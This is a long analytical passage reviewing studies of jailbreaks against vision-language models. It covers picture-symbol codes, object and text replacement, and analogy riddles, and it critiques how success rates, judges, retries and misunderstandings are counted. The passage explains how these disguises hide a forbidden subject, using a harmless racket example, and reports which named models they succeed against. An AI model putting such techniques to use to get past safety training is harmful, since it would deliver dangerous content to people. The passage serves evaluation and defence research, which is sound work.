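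The evidence that models favour their own answers is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than expected, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than expected. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further studies that found family preference, including one in which the judges graded against a rubric. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test whose judges were also among the models tested, compared the results from each judge separately and found no strong pattern of such favouritism.

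It isn't clear whether a judge's preference for its own answers would raise or lower the success rate in a jailbreak test. The judge might rate its own harmful answer as safer than it is, which would lower the rate. Or it might rate the answer as unusually clear and useful, as the rubric requires for the top grade, which would raise the rate.

One biased vote in three probably has a small effect compared with the largest differences in the study. It could hardly explain why the picture code worked on nearly every request to Gemini 3 Flash but on few of those to GPT-5.2, though it could matter for differences of a few points. Publishing each judge's grades separately would help. Azulay and colleagues did this for the riddles, and all three judges found more misunderstandings when the riddles came as pictures than as text.

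### One attempt or five

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. Azulay and colleagues tried each request five times. Their headline figures are best of five, meaning a request counts as a success if any attempt gets full help.

The number of attempts allowed per request greatly affects the measured success rate. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the picture code succeeded on 15.1% of requests with a single attempt and 40.9% when the best of five attempts was counted. Both figures are valid, but the second describes a persistent user, as real attackers are likely to be.

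The two numbers together also say something about where the successes fall. If every attempt had the same 15.1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − (1 − 0.151)⁵ = 1 − 0.849⁵ ≈ 0.56.

The actual best-of-five rate was well below 56%, so some requests must succeed more often than others. If the same requests succeeded on every attempt and the rest never did, the best-of-five rate would be no higher than 15.1%. A mix of the two patterns fits better. For example, if half the requests never worked and the other half worked 30% of the time, a single attempt would succeed 15% of the time and best of five about 42%, close to the real results.

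Luck in the first attempt may explain part of the gap. Across all five attempts, 13.5% of the answers gave full help. Using that figure in the formula gives about 52%, still clearly above 40.9%.

Comparisons between attacks can be misleading when one attack gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak whose inventors reported a success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for a rival, but had allowed their own method 392 answers per request and the rival only one. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

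Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repeating a request works without a jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 7B each of a set of plain harmful requests 50 times, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of the same model, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that an attack that scores well when only the best of many attempts counts may add little to repeating the plain request.

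The text-only controls in Azulay and colleagues' study also had five attempts, so repeated attempts don't give most of the attacks an unfair advantage. The riddles are an exception. According to the paper, each hidden concept had up to three riddles, and the attack counted as a success if any combination of them worked. A request with four hidden concepts could therefore have as many as 3⁴ = 81 combinations, yet the results table lists the same success rate for the riddles under one attempt and under five. The riddles' average success rate probably overstates how well they work compared with the other attacks.

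Scoring each request by the best of five attempts also makes the judges' mistakes matter more. If the panel wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as full help, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 4.9% of requests (1 − 0.99⁵). Object replacement's 4.1% success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 is therefore hard to distinguish from zero without knowing how often the judges err.

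### When the model misses the point

A misunderstanding counts as a failed attack, but unlike a refusal, it doesn't show that the model's safeguards worked. A model that answers a disguised question about rackets by explaining how to peel a banana hasn't understood the question, and a model that was better at reading pictures might have answered it.

Wang and colleagues separate the two with a conditional success rate:

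conditional success rate = successes / (all answers − misunderstandings).

Leaving out the instructions a model misunderstood shows how often it helped when it had understood the request. This correction was small in one test, where models misunderstood 4.1% of the instructions printed in pictures. Leaving these out raised the success rate from 40.6% to 42.3%.

Whether misunderstandings are counted matters much more for attacks that hide the subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 45.8% of its answers to the picture code, misunderstood in 37.2%, gave partial help in 3.5% and gave full help in 13.5%. Excluding the misunderstandings raises the success rate per attempt from 13.5% to about 21.5% (13.5 / 62.8).

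The ordinary rate is the better measure of the danger today, because an attacker gains nothing when the model misunderstands the request. The conditional rate is a guess at how often attacks would succeed if the model understood every request. That guess is sound only if the model would treat the requests it misunderstood like those it understood, which may not be true. For instance, if the puzzles it failed to solve hid the most harmful requests, better understanding might mostly produce more refusals.

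In tests by Azulay and colleagues, the picture code worked 97.5% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash but only 14.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model. They suggest that their attacks may become more effective as models get better at visual reasoning, which is plausible, but this result is a counterexample.

A result can be misleading when the test picture is unclear. Researchers usually make these pictures with image generators, which don't always convey the intended subject. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dressed in Authority*, remade the pictures in MM-SafetyBench with a stronger generator and had GPT-4.1 check whether each one expressed its intended meaning. It rated 70.2% of them ambiguous. One picture meant to show someone breaking into a database looked more like a person filing documents.

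The exact figure deserves some caution because Liu and colleagues were introducing a competing dataset and used a model to do the checking, but even a much lower figure would be a problem. When a picture fails to convey the harmful subject, the model never receives the harmful request, so a low success rate doesn't show how well its safety training works. Azulay and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the generated pictures.

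### Rates that don't count the same things

The main text of Azulay and colleagues' paper counts only full help as a success, but the appendix on text replacement counts partial or full help. The published rates don't show which definition was used for that attack. On Qwen3-VL-32B, 33.0% of all answers gave full help and another 8.6% gave partial help, so the two definitions would give average rates of 33.0% and 41.6%. The published rate for a single attempt is 36.8%, roughly halfway between them. If the paper used the looser definition for text replacement, its results for that attack are somewhat too high compared with those for the other attacks.

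The attacks also seem to have been tested on different numbers of requests. The paper doesn't state this, but it can be inferred from the percentages, because only certain fractions round to a given value. The rates for the picture code fit 159 requests. The rates for object replacement fit 148 on three of the models, 146 on the two Qwen models and 158 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for text replacement fit about 139. Nearly all the rates for HADES are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of 100.

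Perhaps the researchers could not make suitable pictures for every request, though that alone would not explain why the number of missing requests varies between models. Object replacement succeeded on 77 of 148 requests to Gemini 3 Flash, or 52%. If all 11 missing requests had failed, the rate would have been 48%, and if all had succeeded, 55%. The rate for text replacement on Claude Haiku 4.5 is less certain, because few requests succeeded and about 20 were missing. It was 12.9%, but could have been anywhere from 11% to 24% with the missing requests included.

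None of this undermines the main finding that pictures can get several leading models to answer requests they would be expected to refuse. The study's rankings are less reliable when attacks differ by only a few points.

### Why harmless requests belong in the test

A model that refused everything or was broken would have an attack success rate of zero. Hu and colleagues found a broken model with high safety scores when they compared ways of training LLaVA to be safer. One method, which made the model unlearn harmful answers using text alone, gave the best safety scores on two of their benchmarks, including 100% on plain harmful requests. But the model had started to repeat itself, and it scored zero on two standard tests of ordinary ability. Someone who ran only the safety tests would have chosen this method.

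Tests of general ability catch severe failures, but they are less likely to catch over-refusal, where a model works normally but refuses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. *JailbreakBench* (2024) pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. A model that refuses any request containing an alarming word will do well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones.

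Tests of attacks that use altered pictures need the same kind of matching. An object-replacement attack would be paired with a harmless photograph that also has an object out of place, such as the banana at the tennis match, and a harmless question about what is missing. A model that answers the harmless version and refuses the harmful one has distinguished between them, but one that refuses both may be reacting only to the strangeness of the pictures.

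Azulay and colleagues tested only harmful requests in their main experiment. GPT-5.2's low rates could therefore mean that it is good at recognizing hidden harm, or that it refuses many unusual requests, harmful or not. Their data can't distinguish between the two, which matters to users because a model that refuses too readily could also turn down innocent puzzles.

### What researchers disclose and what they hold back

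Publishing an attack helps both people who want to fix the weakness and people who want to exploit it. Researchers therefore usually tell the affected companies before they publish, to give them time to respond, a practice called responsible disclosure. Azulay and colleagues say they did this, but their statement doesn't include dates or describe what the companies changed, so the published rates may no longer apply to the services that people use.

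Disclosure works best for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can add a filter or replace the model for every user at once. The developer of the two open Qwen models in this study can improve the next version but can't repair the copies that people already have.

Researchers also have to decide how much detail to publish. Azulay and colleagues shortened the harmful answers they quote. In the appendix on text replacement, they say they left out the wording used to pressure models into complying, but the paper doesn't follow this rule consistently. Before releasing HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues removed details that could help someone cause harm. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they released only hashes, which are short codes computed from the text that testers can use to check for a match but can't turn back into the original. Wang and colleagues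 released their benchmark for research use only, a condition that depends on users respecting it.

Other researchers can't fully repeat a test if the exact requests, pictures and instructions are withheld, and they can't check the grading without the answers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the success rates, the grading rules and the number of requests and attempts in full, and to share the attack material only with people who can show that they need it. Most of the gaps in Azulay and colleagues' paper concern information that could be made public. They could have explained which requests they left out, or how they counted partial help, without making the attacks any easier to use.

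## What happens when a harmless object or word stands in for a dangerous one?

Suppose again that rackets are a forbidden subject. A user uploads the photograph of the tennis player with a banana, explains that the banana has replaced an object called X, and asks how to restring X. To help, the model has to infer from the scene that X is a racket.

Azulay and colleagues call this object replacement. Their text replacement changes a printed word instead. Suppose a sign in a sports shop window reads "Rackets restrung while you wait". If someone changed the first word but left the lettering, the shop and the display of tennis balls alone, a passer-by could still work out what the shop restrings. As in object replacement, the typed question mentions only X.

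### What the model had to work out

In the object tests, Azulay and colleagues used the same few harmless objects as stand-ins throughout. If they had chosen a new stand-in for each request, some requests could have been easier than others because the object happened to suit the scene. They also aimed to supply three pictures for each hidden word, so one badly generated picture was less likely to make a test fail.

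The typed text described the swap, so the tests measure whether a model can infer what is missing and what it does next. They don't show whether it would have noticed the swap without being told. The user had also openly posed a puzzle, which gave a model good reason to treat the request as suspicious.

Many of the hidden words aren't objects. The 159 requests contained 308 different words and phrases to hide, about two per request, and the published examples include verbs and proper names. A photograph can easily show a racket, but "restring" is harder to show and "without the club's permission" is harder still, whereas printed text can name all three.

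It isn't entirely clear what replaced the harmful words. Azulay and colleagues mention harmless words in their abstract, so the shop sign might read "Bananas restrung while you wait". In the appendix, they describe inserting the placeholder itself, which would give "X restrung while you wait". A plain-language summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* describes removing the word and keeping the surroundings that suggest it. The difference could affect the results because "bananas", unlike X, has a meaning of its own.

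The two attacks share a text-only control, in which a typed sentence for the racket might be "She tightened the strings of her X before the match". But the typed instructions that came with the pictures differed between the two attacks, and those for text replacement included wording meant to push the model to comply. The control can't match both sets of instructions, so at least one comparison reflects a change of wording as well as a change from text to pictures.

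### Success with pictures and with typed sentences

The table gives the percentage of requests on which each method succeeded at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Typed sentences (control) | Object replacement | Text replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8 | 52.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.5 |
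| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.0 | 41.1 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 | 45.6 | 48.6 |

Object replacement succeeded more often than the typed sentences on three models and less often on the other three, but most of these gaps could be due to chance. On Qwen3-VL-32B, object replacement succeeded on 60 of 146 requests and the typed sentences on 57. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 6 and 12 out of 148. With samples this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about ten percentage points between two mid-range success rates. Only the 27-point gap on Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly too large to be explained this way.

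Text replacement produced larger differences, in both directions. It scored 19 to 30 points above the control on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Qwen models but 26 points below it on Gemini 3 Flash. Azulay and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models rely strongly on visual and cultural context to work out a missing word. They don't explain why Gemini 3 Flash did so much worse with edited print than with typed sentences.

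The leads also depend on the number of attempts. Averaged over the six models, the success rates were:

| Method | One attempt (%) | Best of five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed sentences | 25.6 | 28.6 |
| Object replacement | 21.9 | 31.7 |
| Text replacement | 21.3 | 36.4 |

The typed sentences, which served as the control, had the highest success rate when only one attempt counted and the lowest when the best of five counted. Extra attempts barely helped them because the same requests tended to succeed every time. On Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, the control got full help in 36.9% of all answers, and its best-of-five rate was 39.0% of requests. Text replacement got full help in 33.0% of answers, but its published best-of-five rate is 58.1%.

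Part of that 58.1% may come from counting partial help as success, which Azulay and colleagues seem to have done for text replacement. But object replacement also gained about ten points from the extra attempts, and nothing suggests that they used the looser definition there. A more likely explanation is that a typed sentence gives a model much the same clue each time, while a photograph is more ambiguous and the model may interpret it differently on each attempt. The pictures' advantage over text, where they have one, therefore comes largely from repeated attempts. In a typical answer, the two Qwen models were about as likely to give full help after typed sentences as after edited pictures.

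### Which requests succeeded

Azulay and colleagues break down the results by subject for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pooling those five models gives the following rates for object replacement and its control:

| Subject | Object replacement (%) | Typed sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 48 | 47 |
| Illegal activities | 35 | 31 |
| Cybercrime | 24 | 35 |
| Chemical and biological | 19 | 21 |
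| Harassment | 19 | 16 |
| General harm | 13 | 18 |

Misinformation had the highest success rate by far. It accounted for 10 of the 17 requests on which object replacement succeeded against GPT-5.2, and 12 of the 20 on which text replacement succeeded. The published examples in this category ask for persuasive articles, and models might write some of those even without the disguise. Excluding misinformation, object replacement succeeded against GPT-5.2 on 7 of 124 requests, about 6%.

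Cybercrime is the only subject on which object replacement in pictures succeeded much less often than the control, which used typed sentences. Most of that gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash, for which the pictures succeeded on 13 of 32 requests and the typed sentences on 24. Much of what happens inside a computer is hard to photograph, so the pictures may have given the model too little information.

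### Refusing and failing to understand

The judges' grades show how often a model refused and how often it never found the hidden subject. For the Qwen models, the percentages of all answers that received each grade appear to be:

| Model and method | Refusal | Misunderstanding | Partial help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, object replacement | 1.6 | 64.2 | 4.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, text replacement | 16.1 | 49.8 | 7.9 | 26.2 |
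| Qwen3-VL-235B, typed sentences | 12.8 | 59.9 | 1.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, object replacement | 1.9 | 62.6 | 4.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, text replacement | 12.9 | 45.5 | 8.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, typed sentences | 12.4 | 48.2 | 2.4 | 36.9 |

Under object replacement, Qwen3-VL-235B misunderstood about 64% of the time and refused less than 2%. Roughly nine in ten of its failures to give full help were misunderstandings. Excluding misunderstandings, it gave full help in 82% of its answers (29.2 / 35.8), and Qwen3-VL-32B did so in 83%. Difficulty in solving the puzzle was the main protection for both models.

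The grades also show that using object replacement instead of the typed sentences had two opposite effects on Qwen3-VL-32B. Refusals fell from 12.4% to 1.9%, which helped the attack, and misunderstandings rose from 48.2% to 62.6%, which hurt it. These effects aren't visible in the best-of-five success rates, which were almost the same at 41.1% for object replacement and 39.0% for the typed sentences.

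Text replacement did not reduce refusals in this way. Perhaps edited text in an image is closer to the typed examples used to train models to refuse, or perhaps the more insistent accompanying instructions made the models more likely to refuse. The published tests can't distinguish between these explanations because they changed the images and the instructions together.

Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 failed for a different reason. Under text replacement, the model refused in more than 70% of its answers and misunderstood in fewer than 20%. The low attack success rate is therefore much better evidence of working safeguards than a similar rate on a Qwen model would be. However, Claude, like GPT-5.2, may have been reacting to the request's odd form rather than its hidden subject.

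The grade for misunderstanding is also ambiguous, because a model that recognized the racket could avoid the subject by talking about the banana, and a judge would probably grade that as a misunderstanding. This seems unlikely to explain most of the Qwen models' answers, since they helped readily when they did understand. A more direct test would be to ask each model what the missing object is, without asking for anything harmful, and compare its answer with its response to the full request.

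Several features of the test made misunderstanding likely. Many requests had more than one hidden word, and a model could misunderstand the request by getting one of them wrong. If it recovered each word 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would get both words right in only 36% of requests with two hidden words (0.6 × 0.6), and all four right in 13% of requests with four. The typed part of the request would make up for some of these errors, but a bad picture or an abstract word could cause more.

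### What happened when another team ran the attacks

One other group, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), has published results for both attacks. Their paper, *ICO*, compares them with the group's own attack. They used 200 requests, also from HarmBench, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. "Partial or full" in the table includes any answer that gave meaningful information related to the harmful request.

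| Model | Object, full help (%) | Object, partial or full (%) | Text, full help (%) | Text, partial or full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 40.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 25.5 |

Qwen3-VL-32B is the only model that both teams tested. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, it gave full help on 8.0% of requests with object replacement and 21.0% with text replacement, compared with 41.1% and 58.1% in the original study. These rates may not be directly comparable, because the original figures count the best of five attempts and Zhu and colleagues don't state how many they allowed. If they allowed one, it would be fairer to compare their rates with the grades for all of the model's answers in the original study.

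When partial and full help are counted together, the results for text replacement agree fairly well. Zhu and colleagues found such help on 39.0% of requests, compared with 41.6% of answers in the original study. The judges differed more on full help, which was 21.0% in the new test and 33.0% in the original. The results for object replacement agreed less well. Partial or full help fell from 35.5% of answers in the original study to 16.5% of requests in the new one.

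Differences in the pictures could explain this, since object replacement works only if the missing object can still be inferred from the edited scene. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 choose which words to hide, so the placeholders probably differed from those in the original study. Researchers promoting a new attack also have little reason to tune older ones for the best results. The results from Zhu and colleagues are still useful as the only outside check. They suggest that both attacks work to some extent outside the original laboratory, but that the original success rates for object replacement may be hard to reproduce.

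As in the tests by Azulay and colleagues, an OpenAI model had low rates and a fast Gemini model had high ones, although the specific models were different. GPT-5.4 Nano gave full help on 5 of 200 object-replacement requests and partial help on another 23, so it must have understood at least some of the requests for which it withheld full help. Some of those 23 answers may have been safe-completions, which a judge might grade as partial help. The paper doesn't separate refusals from misunderstandings, so its results don't show why the other 172 requests got no help.

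### Would better visual reasoning help the attacker?

Azulay and colleagues suggest that these attacks could become more effective as models improve, and the grades for Qwen3-VL-235B show how much more effective they could become. Suppose a later version misunderstood 32% of requests under object replacement instead of 64%. If it responded to the newly understood requests as it now responds to those it already understands, full help would rise from 29% of answers to about 55%. If it refused all of them, full help would stay at 29% and refusals would rise from 2% to about 34%.

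Some evidence supports the first outcome. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, text replacement got full help on 7.5% of requests to Qwen3-VL-8B and 21.0% of requests to the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. The two models belong to the same family, so the larger one may be better at working out what the edited print used to say. The trend doesn't continue in the original study, where both attacks succeeded slightly less often on Qwen3-VL-235B than on Qwen3-VL-32B. The 235B model also misunderstood slightly more often.

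Better understanding of a substitution can also help a model refuse. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) tested a text-only forerunner of these attacks. In one case, "potato" stood for "dieting" in a request to promote dangerous habits. Llama 3.3 70B refused, which the paper attributes to the model recognizing the harmful intent. That interpretation is plausible but unproven, because the model gave only a bare refusal that didn't mention dieting.

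With typed sentences, the attack succeeded on 58.8% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash but only 19.0% of those to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more capable Pro model is unlikely to be worse at filling in a missing word, so it probably worked out the hidden subject and refused more often. Its advantage largely disappeared with pictures. Object replacement succeeded on 45.6% of requests to Pro and 52.0% of those to Flash, while text replacement worked better on Pro (48.6%) than on Flash (32.8%).

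Greater ability seems to protect a model only if it also learns to refuse dangerous subjects that it has inferred. Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently refused them more reliably when it inferred them from sentences than from pictures. Whether newer models still show this difference is unknown, because no published study appears to have tested either replacement attack on the leading models of late 2026.

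## Is a request in a picture less well guarded than the same request in text?

Azulay and colleagues regard results like Gemini 3.1 Pro's as evidence of a cross-modality gap, in which safety training on text protects a model less well when the same harmful intent is expressed in a picture. If this were true in general, a developer could test a model thoroughly with text, find it safe, and still release a model that failed once people uploaded images.

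They state the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In their plain-language summary, they write that text safety training "does not automatically transfer to pictures", which one clear failure would establish. In the paper, they call the failure "systematic and broadly reproducible", which needs much more evidence. On their project page, they claim only that picture attacks work about as well as typed ones and sometimes much better.

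A fair test gives the same model the same request in text and in a picture. Overall safety scores for the two forms can't settle the question. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a safety report on GPT-5.2 and other leading models, found that GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 54% of jailbreak attempts in text and 97% of those with pictures. The other four models they tested were also safer with pictures. But the two sets used different attacks, and the text set included methods that adapt over a long conversation. The difference may only mean that people have developed stronger attacks in text.

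### The strongest case for a gap

The largest difference on a single model comes from the picture code. Suppose again that rackets are a forbidden subject. Each word of "How do I restring a racket?" gets its own symbol, such as a blue star for "restring". One picture shows the key, which pairs symbols with words, and another shows the question as a row of symbols. To answer, the model has to use the key to reconstruct the question. The typed version replaces the symbols with invented words and gives both the key and the coded question as text.

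On Claude Haiku 4.5, the picture code succeeded on 65 of 159 requests (40.9%) and the typed code on 17 (10.7%), counting the best of five attempts. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it appears in five of the six categories of harm. Cybercrime accounts for almost half of it, with 24 successes for the picture code and 2 for the typed code. For misinformation, both codes succeeded on 9 of 27 requests.

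In the grades for individual answers, Claude refused 95.2% of the time with the typed code and 45.8% of the time with the picture code. Misunderstandings rose from 0.6% to 37.2%, which accounts for about three-quarters of the drop in refusals. But full help also rose, from 3.9% to 13.5%, and confusion can't explain that increase.

It is less clear which feature of the pictures caused this. The key spells out every word of the request, so a model given the typed version can react to any alarming words without decoding anything. The picture version prints the same words in an image, so the comparison may partly measure whether Claude reacts to printed words as strongly as to typed ones. FigStep's printed requests also worked unusually well on this model, so a general weakness with printed words could explain both results.

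Claude may also have been more likely to refuse the typed code because of its form. A message full of invented words closely resembles a known kind of jailbreak, while a table of coloured symbols looks more like a children's puzzle. Azulay and colleagues could have checked this by sending harmless questions in both codes and counting the refusals.

### Riddles point the other way

The riddles hide a subject behind an analogy. For example, if a painter goes with a brush and a cook goes with a pan, what goes with a tennis player? The answer is a racket, which the riddle never names or shows. The attacker uses a riddle for each hidden word and then asks the model about the answers. One version gives the model pictures of the scenes, and the other gives it written descriptions.

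The table gives the percentage of requests on which each version of the code and the riddles succeeded, counting the best of five attempts.

| Model | Typed code | Picture code | Typed riddles | Picture riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
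| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 62.3 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 6.3 |

The riddles worked better as text on every model, by 11 to 26 percentage points. The largest difference was on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is also the model with the best evidence that requests in pictures are less well guarded.

The difference between the typed and picture versions of the code is also smaller on most other models than on Claude. On four of the six models, the two versions differ by no more than four requests out of 159. The only other sizeable difference is on Gemini 3 Flash, where the typed code already succeeded on 142 requests and the picture code on 155.

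### Adding up all the comparisons

The paper reports 23 pairs of results comparing a picture attack with its typed control on the same model. The project page adds a result missing from the paper's table, for the typed riddles on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages below cover all six models.

| Attack | Models on which the picture version did better | Average success, pictures (%) | Average success, typed (%) |
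|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4 of 6 | 56 | 49 |
| Object replacement | 3 of 6 | 32 | 29 |
| Text replacement | 4 of 6 | 36 | 29 |
| Riddles | 0 of 6 | 26 | 44 |
| All | 11 of 24 | 37 | 37 |

The picture version succeeded more often than the text version in 11 of the paper's 23 pairs, and the text version did in the added pair. Averaged over all 24 pairs, the two forms did equally well. The count is rough because some of the leads are only three or four requests and both replacement attacks are compared with the same typed sentences. If only single attempts are counted, the picture version leads in 10 of the 23 pairs.

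An average may be the wrong measure of security, since an attacker needs only one weak point. An alternative is to compare, for each model, the highest rate reached by any typed version with the highest reached by any of the four picture attacks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, these are 39.6% for the typed riddles and 40.9% for the picture code. The two Qwen models also show almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash is somewhat more vulnerable to pictures (97.5%, against 89.3% for text), while GPT-5.2 is more vulnerable to text (24.5%, against 14.4% for pictures).

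Only Gemini 3.1 Pro has a large gap on this measure, with 48.6% for pictures and 19.0% for text. It is arguably a better example of the problem than Claude, whose safeguards failed about as often on text as on pictures when a riddle replaced the code. The generous scoring of the riddles probably inflates their figures, but it applied to both pictures and text.

### Do misunderstandings hide the gap?

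In reply to the riddle results, Azulay and colleagues argue that pictures of an analogy are more ambiguous than descriptions of it, so models more often fail to find the answer. A drawing of a cook beside a pan might be about tools, kitchens or dinner, while a written description can make the relation plainer. On this view, models give less help with harmful requests in pictures because they understand them less often, rather than because safeguards stop them.

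Models did misunderstand the picture riddles more often. On Claude Haiku 4.5, misunderstandings rose from 37.1% of answers to 67.8%, and on Qwen3-VL-235B from 38.1% to 70.4%. But the reply can also be tested. If misunderstanding were the only factor, a model that understood a riddle should help about as often in either form. If there were also a cross-modality gap, it should help more often with pictures.

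The conditional success rate, which leaves out misunderstandings, allows this check. The table gives it for eight comparisons.

| Attack and model | Full help among understood answers, pictures (%) | Full help among understood answers, typed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Code, Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.6 | 60.7 |
| Object replacement, Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.6 | 65.1 |
| Object replacement, Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.9 | 71.2 |
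| Text replacement, Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.2 | 65.1 |
| Text replacement, Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.6 | 71.2 |
| Riddles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| Riddles, Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.4 | 54.6 |

The reply works for the riddles on Qwen3-VL-235B, where the two rates are about equal, but not for Claude. When Claude understood a picture riddle, it gave full help about half as often as when it understood a typed one, and it refused 80% of the time instead of 60%. If Claude had understood the picture riddles as often as the typed ones and otherwise responded the same way, full help would have risen from 5.4% of answers to about 10.5%, still less than half the 22.2% it gave for typed riddles.

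Azulay and colleagues also publish a second set of grades for the riddles, based on the most successful combination for each request. The rates of help are higher in this set, but the pattern is the same. Claude gave full help in about 54% of the typed cases it understood and 35% of the picture cases.

The rest of the table supports their theory better. Once misunderstandings are excluded, both code comparisons and both object-replacement comparisons show more help with pictures. The raw success rates largely hid this difference for object replacement on the Qwen models. Text replacement shows the opposite, perhaps because its instructions are more insistent.

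The conditional rate is limited evidence because the riddles a model understands as pictures may differ from those it understands as text. The subjects that are easiest to draw may also be the easiest to recognize as dangerous, which would make Claude look more careful with pictures than it is. So the riddles are not good evidence that pictures are better guarded than text, but they can't count as evidence that pictures are less well guarded either.

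### The same words, typed or printed

Codes and riddles make it hard to compare pictures with text, because a puzzle in a picture is never quite the same puzzle in words. A simpler test is to give the model the same sentence either typed or printed in an image, so that it only has to read.

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *MMJailBench*. They combined each of 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request (such as a story or an academic exercise), five kinds of accompanying picture, and two ways of delivering the instruction (typed as text or printed in an image). They sent the resulting 16,320 inputs to 16 models and collected 261,120 answers. Because every combination appears in both typed and printed form, a difference in the totals can't come from one form having harder requests or more persuasive framings.

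Typed instructions succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than printed ones. Excluding misunderstood instructions narrows the difference only to about 8.5 points (50.89% for typed, 42.34% for printed), so reading errors explain little of it.

The difference between typed and printed requests was 0.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, above 34 for both Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 50.5 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Wang and colleagues give the size of each difference but not its direction, though some of the directions can be worked out. If all 16 differences favoured typed requests, their average would be 13.3 points. The actual average is 10.1, so some must favour printed requests, but those can add up to only about 25 points. The three largest differences each exceed that, so they must all favour typed requests. For these three models, printing a request in a picture made it much less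 likely to succeed.

Both conditions included a picture, so the test compares two ways of delivering an instruction rather than conversations with and without pictures.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) got a similar result by sending 1,000 existing jailbreak prompts both as text and as pictures of the text. The success rate was 36% for text and at most 8% for pictures on GPT-4o, 47% and 22% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 85% and 75% on Mistral Large 3. The two rates were nearly equal on a small Qwen model. However, the prompts came from attacks designed for text, so they may have lost some of their effect as pictures for reasons that have little to do with safeguards on pictures.

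### Studies that did find a gap

Two other tests suggest that a request is less well guarded in a picture than in text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) took requests from MM-SafetyBench and moved the whole instruction into the picture without changing its meaning. Harmful answers became more common on all three open models, by an average of 3.7 points for Qwen, 7.9 for InternVL and 9.3 for LLaVA. The increases are modest, and the averages include comparisons with versions of the benchmark that already had part of the request in a picture.

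*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found much larger increases in open models that reason before they answer. The test gave each model written safety guidance along with 100 harmful instructions from FigStep, first as text and then in pictures. With pictures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 51.5% on LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% on R1-OneVision and from 2.0% to 21.0% on MiMo-VL-7B-RL. The LLaVA-CoT result is probably the cleanest evidence that a safeguard can work in text and not carry over to pictures, although it concerns guidance supplied with the request, not what the model learned in training.

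These results may differ from the previous ones because the requests differ. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep mostly ask for harmful things directly, and refusal training works best on direct requests in text. A model may therefore miss such a request in a picture even though it would catch it in text. *MMJailBench* and Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* used requests that already contained a jailbreak. The jailbreak weakens the model's refusals even in text, so printing the words in a picture may mainly make them less persuasive or harder to follow.

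Claude's results with the code fit this explanation. It refused nearly all the typed codes, which left plenty of room for pictures to do better, whereas many of the typed riddles had already got past it. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted most of the typed codes, and switching to pictures barely changed their results, so pictures don't always work better when the text version is well guarded. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly by sending the same models plain and wrapped versions of the same requests as both text and pictures.

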